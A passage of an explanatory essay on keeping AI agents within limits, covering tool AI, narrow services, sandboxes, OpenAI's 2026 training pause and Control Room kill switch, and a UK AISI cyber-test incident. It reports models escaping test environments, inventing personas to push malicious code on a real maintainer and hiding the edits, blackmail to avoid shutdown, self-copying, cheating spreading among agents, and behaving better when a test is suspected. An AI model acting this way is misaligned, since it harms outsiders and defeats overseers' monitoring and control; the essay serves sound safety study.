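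A tool might also influence the person who reads its answers. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several ways a system that only answers questions could do this. For example, its answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replies that a designer can choose what the adviser is optimised for. Suppose the traveller follows honest advice to take the taxi only half the time, and otherwise takes the train. With the earlier figures, her chance of catching the flight is ½ × 97% + ½ × 90% = 93.5%. If the adviser falsely tells her that the trains have stopped running, she always takes the taxi and her chance rises to 97%. An adviser trained on whether she catches the flight will therefore learn to lie. The two training targets are:

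- P(success | message), the chance of success after the adviser sends a given message;
- P(success | action), the chance of success if the traveller takes a given action.

The second target removes the incentive, because the adviser earns its score by reporting 97% for the taxi and 90% for the train, whatever she then does. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages. The method also leaves the unreadable plan as dangerous as before, since a forecast that a molecule will cure a disease can be accurate without covering the molecule's other effects.

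### An AI that only explains

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further than Karnofsky in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict without goals of its own. One part proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions by weighing all the theories, so its answers are uncertain wherever good theories disagree. Scientists could use it to speed up research. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to do harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

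With invented numbers, suppose the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5% risk, and three theories fit the evidence:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail based on the average allows the action. A more cautious guardrail assumes the worst, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, so it uses theory C's estimate and blocks the action. Bengio and several of the same colleagues had worked out the mathematics of this cautious version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Its drawback is that it also blocks harmless actions whenever one plausible theory predicts a high risk of harm.

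The 2024 paper tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with levers that could set off an explosion. A small set of theories is enough to describe that machine, but a guardrail for a company's software agents would face more theories than any computer could list. A neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and an agent looking for a way past the guardrail would be looking for errors in the approximation. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no trained Scientist AI. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build one.

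It is also hard to keep a predictor from affecting what it predicts. A public forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, so a system trained for accuracy could score better by making self-fulfilling forecasts. One remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This solves the problem in the bank example, but it makes the answer less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after they act on it.

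### Many narrow services instead of one general agent

Drexler's main proposal, *comprehensive AI services*, gives up generality in favor of a collection of systems that each do one kind of job, such as translating text or designing a machine part. Developing new services is itself one of the services, so the collection could eventually do everything that people want from a general AI. Each job has limits on its scope, computing resources and time. Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A translation system may need extensive knowledge of the world, but that knowledge doesn't expand the job it is given.

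In this scheme, developers use AI systems to build a better translator and then replace the old one, so the product doesn't improve itself. Drexler argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so rapid progress in AI wouldn't require an agent that rewrites its own code. He also argues that strong optimisation can constrain a system's behaviour, because resources spent on abilities outside the job are wasted. The worry behind quantilizers is that harder optimisation turns up stranger plans, but both claims can be true. Optimising a translator for speed and accuracy may remove abilities unrelated to translation, while a system that chooses actions in the world can find an action that looks unrelated to its task but raises its score.

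Drexler calls the remaining risks "ample". The AI services he proposes could help someone build a dangerous general agent, and he wants further study of how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Suppose a company connects a planning service to purchasing and email-writing services, and nobody checks what passes between them. Each service does a narrow job, but together they can pursue a goal across the whole business.

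*Bounded AI*, a 2025 proposal, conjectures that some combinations of abilities are enough to provide much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. It recommends that developers build systems with such combinations, and gives AlphaFold as an existing example.

Bounded AI asks for four assurances. Both inside and outside its assigned field, the system's effects must stay within acceptable limits, and people must be able to interrupt it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The less certain people are that the effects will stay within those limits, the more they need to be able to interrupt the system. Interruption only helps if people notice the damage early enough, which they can reasonably expect to do with a warehouse robot but not with a subtle flaw in a vaccine. The proposal therefore excludes fields that people don't understand well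 enough to set the limits. This includes AI safety research as a whole, although AI may do parts of that research whose results people can check.

### Do useful and dangerous abilities come apart?

Both proposals can work only if useful abilities are separable from dangerous ones. There was some evidence for this in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 model answered science questions at doctoral level but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. Human abilities can be similarly uneven. Someone with dyscalculia has great trouble with arithmetic but may otherwise have normal intelligence. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that many abilities share a common source.

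The gaps in o1 are weak support for a safety plan because nobody put them there on purpose, and the next round of training could close them unintentionally. A developer would need gaps in the right places that remained as the model improved. One suggestion is to train a model for drug research without teaching it about politics or society, so that it would be bad at manipulating people. In a half-serious version, a scientist AI knows only Sumerian, and a second AI passes on only text about medicine. If the scientist AI escaped, it could communicate with very few people.

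An AI for drug design can more plausibly be denied the power to act on a large scale than an AI for programming. A system that can find the faults in a program can help repair them or exploit them, and the software that confines an AI is also a program. The more helpful such a system is to a security engineer, the less a developer can rely on it being unable to break out. The supporters of Bounded AI recognise this and call a field *high-risk* when the ability to do great good there is hard to separate from the ability to do unacceptable damage. They include medical research, self-driving cars and software for life-critical systems, so the range of safe uses may be narrowest where demand for AI is greatest.

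A bound may also not last, because instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to acquire the abilities it lacks. Drexler replies that not every goal produces such a reason, and that services with bounded goals can do the work. His reply is persuasive for a translator that handles one document and stops, but whether it holds for the airport assistant depends on how likely the ordinary options are to succeed. If the trains and taxis are running, the assistant gains little by learning to contact the airline, but if both fail, contacting the airline may be its only chance to raise its score.

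Freezing a model after training only partly prevents it from gaining the power to act on a large scale. A frozen model can't change its own network, but it can still acquire a password, a faster computer or the help of another agent. Supporters of bounded AI point out that the relevant ability is that of the whole system, including the software around the model. Measuring the model alone doesn't show what it can do once a developer connects it to a web browser and a bank account.

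### Permissions, budgets and approvals

Software engineers already restrict what programs can reach, and they apply the same methods to AI agents. How much restriction an agent needs depends on how much the model controls. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set out a scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025):

| Level | What the model controls |
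|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
| Tool caller | Which functions the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs beyond limits set in advance |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they give AI more control, and they oppose building fully autonomous systems at all. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. A fully autonomous system might have launched a counterattack before anyone noticed the error.

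Coding agents now write and run programs all day, so it is the limits around them that keep them below the top level. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes such limits for Codex, the company's coding agent. A *sandbox* restricts what a program can access while it runs. A user who wants the agent to sort photographs, for example, might let it change files only in the picture folder and block its network access so that it can't upload the photographs.

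Codex's standard settings for a coding project are a compromise between security and usefulness. Codex may edit the project's files but not certain settings that control its own behaviour. It may read most other files on the computer, because ordinary programming tools need them, and this can expose passwords stored there. Network access is off, which prevents uploads but stops Codex from downloading components it may need for the project.

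OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible within these limits. An agent could alter a program that the user's text editor runs automatically, and the altered program would run outside the sandbox when the user saved a file. This is a small-scale version of the tool AI problem, because the agent stays within its permissions and its work takes effect through someone else's ordinary action.

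Budgets can limit how much an AI spends and how long it can act. Suppose the airport assistant has £60 to spend and a login that expires when the flight leaves. If any helpers it starts draw on the same £60, it can't hire a hundred of them. It also can't do anything next week, because its login will have expired. But it can still make the false fault report with one phone call, so it needs a list of permitted contacts as well.

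Requiring approval is meant to stop harmful actions that permissions and budgets miss. The agent does reversible things by itself and asks a person before doing anything irreversible, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. The office-task experiments showed that such a rule can prevent over half of the unauthorised changes, though agents finish somewhat less work. The rule is harder to rely on when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 requests a day, one request in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and reviewers catch 95% of those. Ten harmful requests arrive each day, and one gets through every two days on average. The company could send most requests to an automatic reviewer, which is cheaper, but safety would then depend on a second AI.

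### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The most detailed public test of these limits on a very capable model came from an accident. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training had to find information about a particular person using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Its search tool returned irrelevant results. The model then gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot.

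OpenAI's written argument that the training was safe assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though, as IANS reports, the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

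It was the second such failure in three months. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that between the two incidents OpenAI cut the number of connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging and checking identities. OpenAI also had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining connections, and they found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services". Models with "no internet access" therefore still had a handful of narrow connections, nearly all of which a capable agent could use.

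When training resumed, OpenAI ran it without internet access, citing the current state of alignment research and monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. It also changed how it starts and stops research jobs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The goal is a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls this standard aspirational for AI.

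OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new stopping mechanism, a central system that every research job involving a model must go through. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A job gets an identification number from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the computers that run the model check that number with Control Room.
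3. To stop the job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to cancel the number, and the model produces nothing more for that job.
4. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are refused.

Stopping takes up to 35 seconds because the computers briefly store earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh. The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. If they all belonged to one job, they could do about 97 hours of combined work in the 35 seconds after the order to stop.

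In September, though, most of the delay came before any such order, while people worked out what had happened. A faster switch would have saved little of those two and a half hours. More importantly, a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. That removes the wait for a decision, but it still depends on the monitoring detecting the access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out which protections apply at each stage of a model's life. 日本時事新聞 summarises them:

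| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in closed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI's models now run in a sandbox with few permissions, on virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers, within a network cut off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI believes alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm, and that the July incident showed isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model either.

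The isolation ends when employees start using the model for real work. It can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and computing infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Employees who use Codex must by default run a reviewer that judges potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. Monitoring also continues, particularly for data leaving the company. But OpenAI applies the strictest limits on the model's power during exercises and loosens them when the model begins the work it was built for.

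## Do today's AI agents have a fixed goal, and do they keep to their tasks?

Once an OpenAI model is deployed, the company relies partly on the model's own disposition to stay within its task. The theorems about fixed goals give reason to worry about that disposition, but they concern agents that have a goal from the start. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well, without writing a goal into it. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside the finished network should be called a goal.

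### Does training put a target into a network?

People often describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that wants reward. Turner, whose theorems on power are about reward functions, rejected that description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The argument depends on what the training algorithm does with the reward. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, each action changes the network's weights θ by:

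Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

R is the reward that followed action *a* in situation *s*, and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely next time. The reward sets the size of the change, but the network need not receive R as an input or represent it anywhere. On Turner's account, reward shapes habits of thought, and those habits may be about timetables and fares instead of reward.

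Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably picks reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Suppose the airport assistant learned from thousands of trips, earning a point whenever a log recorded that the traveller had boarded, and that it can now edit the log. A reward optimiser would write "boarded" and leave her at home. An assistant that had only learned to check trains and compare prices would have no particular reason to edit the log. Turner later specified that the essay is about policy-gradient training without a model of the environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that plans by predicting its own future reward, as BoMAI does.

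In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already distinguished the training objective from what a network learns to pursue. They warned that training might produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a network that searches among possible plans for the ones that score best on a target of its own. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people seek food and friendship for their own sake and use contraception. Training selects only for behaviour, so any internal target that produces good behaviour during training will be rewarded. An assistant would earn the same rewards whether its target was the traveller boarding or the log reading "boarded", as long as the log was accurate. Hubinger and colleagues expected hard and varied tasks to favour search, because one compact search procedure can handle more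 situations than a long list of stored responses.

The case that worried them most is *deceptive alignment*. If a model has a goal that extends beyond training, and understands that training would change that goal, it has a reason to behave well until the threat of modification has passed. This is a form of Bostrom's goal preservation, in which the model protects its goal from the training process. Deceptive alignment would also make good behaviour in tests hard to interpret.

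A reader can accept Turner's essay and still expect a trained network to maximise something. Both works argue that reward need not become the target. Neither establishes how much of a particular network's behaviour comes from pursuing any target at all, which would take evidence from real models.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never delivers exactly the objective a developer specified, even if the developer specified it perfectly. They start from a standard result in the theory of machine learning. Let L measure how badly a model does on the real objective, f̂ be the model that comes out of training and f\* the best possible model. Then:

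L(f̂) − L(f\*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

The approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. The estimation error arises because the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the world. The optimisation error arises because developers stop training before finding the best weights. No error can be negative, so the model meets its objective only if all three are zero. In practice they never are. Maier and colleagues consider the estimation error the most serious, because it changes what the model learns to do. For example, a vision model may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them and then miss an insect on an unusual background.

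They add that the developer's objective is itself a proxy for the real aim, and that strong optimisation can make the two diverge. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will cause this, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

The decomposition is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how large or dangerous the errors are. A classifier that mislabels one insect in a thousand fails to meet its objective but has no rival aim. The inference from "not exactly the objective" to loss of control depends on the claim that nobody can tell a harmless gap from a disastrous one without a mathematical description of it. That is a fair reason for caution but a weak basis for a forecast. The argument also counts against some of the pessimists' own results. Marklund and colleagues proved their minimum for an agent that maximises its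 proxy, and if Maier and colleagues are right, training doesn't produce such an agent.

### Do models pursue reward, or anything else, consistently?

Models exploit flaws in how people grade them. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded.

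In a later post on the website turntrout, Turner responds to people who ask whether such behaviour refutes the 2022 essay. Turner says that "reward hacking" nearly always means finding an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code, whereas the essay denied that training would produce systems that mainly seek to trigger the reward function for its own sake. The distinction is sound, but a false solution does the same damage whatever the motive. Metagaming also comes closer than a hard-coded answer to what Turner denied. A model that thinks about the grade does not necessarily prefer it to the finished job, but it already has much of the knowledge that a reward optimiser would need.

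Researchers have also asked models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit improved as models grew larger, which suggests that larger models give more coherent answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to survey questions about values varied a great deal with the format of the question. Even perfectly coherent answers would only show what a model says when asked, and a target in the sense that matters here has to govern what the model does during a job.

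Behavioral tests have found little sign that models bring a fixed goal to every task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in the four models tested. UK AISI later placed models partway through work in which sabotage had already begun. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview often disguised what it was doing. A model with a fixed goal of sabotaging research should start sabotage as well as continue it, so these results fit better with a tendency to continue whatever is under way.

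### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a challenge in a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for testing. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models:

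| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing harmful code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several online personas to press the project's maintainer into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI tools. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the machine it ran on, since the open internet connection made that unnecessary.

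The assignment was a *task* in Arbital's sense, because the agent had one piece of data to find and nothing more to gain afterwards. The agent still took initiative with nonlocal effects, because the ordinary routes had failed. The airport assistant would find it worthwhile to contact the airline in the same situation. According to UK AISI, the prompt in a number of runs misled the agent into believing that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. But the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it to use the internet only for downloads, or to leave real people alone. The institute had assumed that a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told.

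### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the incident was a case of mistaking real people for fictional ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

An agent on a long job produces more text than it can read at once, so its software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They applied up to 16 edits to it, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked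 the model direct questions about the maintainer.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used these more often than any other model they tested. For example, it noticed a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers have such a file. The invalid justifications all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was permissible, whereas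 ordinary mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

Like Mythos 5, three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often went ahead with the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would hurt real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between words and conduct depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Many of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about real harm; the share that did ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

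The replays don't prove that the model is a ruthless maximiser, because they begin when the attack is already in progress. A model that tends to continue its recent behaviour, as some of the BioBlue runs suggest models do, would keep attacking without ranking outcomes. The one-sided justifications are better evidence of a target, since a model acting out of habit wouldn't need to justify itself. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to analyse. If they are right, the target came from the prompt and would change with the task. Only the strong tendency to finish the task would stay constant, and the results can be explained without a secret goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues feared.

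Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its own account on the same day in October. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. The company restarted the main run from a particular point in the record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. So the behaviour is due to something about Mythos 5 and not to the starting situation alone.

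Anthropic had earlier examined similar incidents in its own testing, where Claude's behaviour was more excusable. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic still found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour in its own incident, because this reasoning gave an innocent explanation for it.

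### Eight models, a hundred scenarios

To find out whether the July incident was a freak event, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge and named the permitted target. No attack was under way, so the momentum that complicates the replays is much less of a problem here. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short:

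| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

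Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have rates of 0%, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it didn't expect the attack to work. GPT-5.5's result may therefore reflect limited skill more than restraint, and a more capable model with the same disposition could have a worse record. The rates for the OpenAI models in the table are consistent with this, rising from 0% to 7% to 32% with each release.

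OpenAI's own evaluations found GPT-6 Astra, its newest model in the table, less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both this finding and the institute's can be true, because OpenAI averaged over many situations and the institute tested one kind. The institute's figure is also harder to interpret because in 89% of runs Astra stated in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that the attacks were outside its instructions either way. That is true, but attacks in an exercise the model has identified as fictional are weaker evidence of danger than attacks on real victims would be.

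### Overreach outside cyber tests

All these results come from cybersecurity, where the agent's assigned task is already to break into systems. There is less evidence from other fields. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental convergence directly. It tested the hypothesis that models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, are more likely to adopt dangerous intermediate goals than models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model told only to make money began trying to copy itself. This matches Omohundro's prediction for the chess robot, but the paper calls its experiments initial, and a model's response to a test scenario is better evidence of what it will propose than of what it would carry out.

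In one case from ordinary use, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a contribution from a software agent built on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Anthropic cites the episode as a real-world warning in its summer 2026 research on agent misconduct, which ran simulations on models from six developers. Anthropic designed the simulations to find misconduct, so the results show that it can occur, but not how often.

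Agents can also learn overreach from one another. In UK AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Agents that seldom cheated on their own cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent also cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

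An agent that always maximised its score would have cheated even when working alone, provided it had noticed the opportunity. Vaid's agents behaved more as if they took their standards from the agents around them. This counts against a fixed goal, but it is still worrying, because a company that tested agents one at a time and then deployed them in teams would measure only the 2% and underestimate the cheating.

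### Restraint by written rule

Developers have responded mostly by writing documents that tell models how to behave, which they also use to guide training. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks an agent to work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The scope should specify which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause to ask. It should also include a time or condition after which the agent stops unless a person renews its permission. The agent should keep side effects small and tell the user about them. It may not adopt further goals of its own, such as self-preservation or gathering resources.

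Earlier researchers tried to express many of the same limits as formulas. The *Model Spec* uses no formula for impact, because a language model can interpret "side effect" roughly as a person would. The model can distinguish the lives saved by a cancer cure from the harm done by a careless one, which most impact measures could not do.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses drastic action more directly. If Claude has doubts about a task, it should raise them or decline to continue rather than take dramatic action on its own. It should take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for human approval is most likely to be worth the delay. If it meets an obstacle in a long task, it may report that it sees no way to finish, which is much better than getting around a safeguard. It should be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't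 real or that a rule doesn't apply.

That last passage describes the mistake Mythos 5 made about six months later. When a rule is written in ordinary language, the model has to decide when it applies, and a model strongly inclined to finish its task can decide that it doesn't. An impact measure that penalised any contact with outsiders would at least have applied whether or not the maintainer was an AI.

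Rules seem to work better when they are in the model's context during the job. The explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in most of the replays, whereas facts about the maintainer had stopped it in none. Similarly, Claude Code took unrequested actions far more often after researchers deleted the statement of scope from its prompt. The July test had no such statement about outsiders. But a ban that fails in 12% of cases is a poor safeguard by itself, and someone has to anticipate an action to forbid it.

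### Why do newer models behave better?

In the institute's test, every Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5 had an attack rate of 1% or less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be better at recognising a test.

The table offers some evidence that training can help keep a model within the limits of its task. The newer Claude models mostly stopped because an attack was out of scope or harmful, which is the sort of reason we would expect from a model trained to respect those limits. Mythos 5, by contrast, stopped when it met practical obstacles.

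However, a model that behaved well because it suspected a test would give the same reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, and the newer models were much more likely to do so. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment. They also suspect that awareness of being tested explains part of Opus 5.5's clean record in the replays.

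A model that recognises a test may be behaving as it always does, or it may behave well only when observed. The results can't distinguish between the two, an uncertainty that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. A better experiment would use situations that the newer models take for ordinary work. The institute says it is working on more realistic simulations, but more capable models are also likely to get better at recognising them.

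### How much can such tests show?

Sceptics had criticised tests of this kind a year earlier. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which UK AISI itself found that many tests for hidden misconduct relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. In Anthropic's best-known experiment of that year, models were given a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal his affair if he shut it down. The researchers had closed off the model's milder options until blackmail was one of the few left. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like.

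The main complaint doesn't apply to the July 2026 incident, since nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on a stranger. The follow-up work also met several of the institute's own standards. It varied how much evidence the model had that the maintainer was real, compared models under the same conditions and counted the runs. But it can't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off the usual filters, which users of the released models can't do. The institute knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

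Small rates are also hard to measure. If a model attacks outsiders in 1% of difficult jobs, the chance of seeing no attack in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate just under 1% would therefore still be plausible after 300 runs without an attack. At that rate, a company that gave the model 10,000 difficult jobs a day could see almost 100 attacks a day.

Tests before release had given little warning. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 later scored 60% and Opus 4.8 scored 8%. Part of that gap may be artificial, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room in its working text before it could go further. But Mythos 5 also behaved differently from other Claude models in replays of the incident, so the earlier assessment probably missed a real difference. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment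 failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed how far a developer can argue from such evidence to safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. It bases this conclusion on claims that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that their known faults would do little expected harm, and that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive fault nobody has noticed. It also claims that monitoring and other barriers would limit the damage. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

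In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and METR kept all its conclusions.

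Optimists can cite METR's judgement that the present danger is low, since METR is an independent evaluator and was free to disagree. Pessimists can reply that a model which is safe because it couldn't do much damage has not been shown to respect its limits. A post from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, raises the related question of whether the tests in Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview would reliably have exposed a model with coherent bad aims. The July incident doesn't settle that question, because Mythos 5 pursued its task more or less in the open, on a public website, where a volunteer caught it.

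Limited capability is also the part of METR's reasoning that is changing fastest. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November release, thezvi tentatively accepts that the risk from misalignment remains low, and cites a new METR estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3.

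## Do competing developers leave time for limits?

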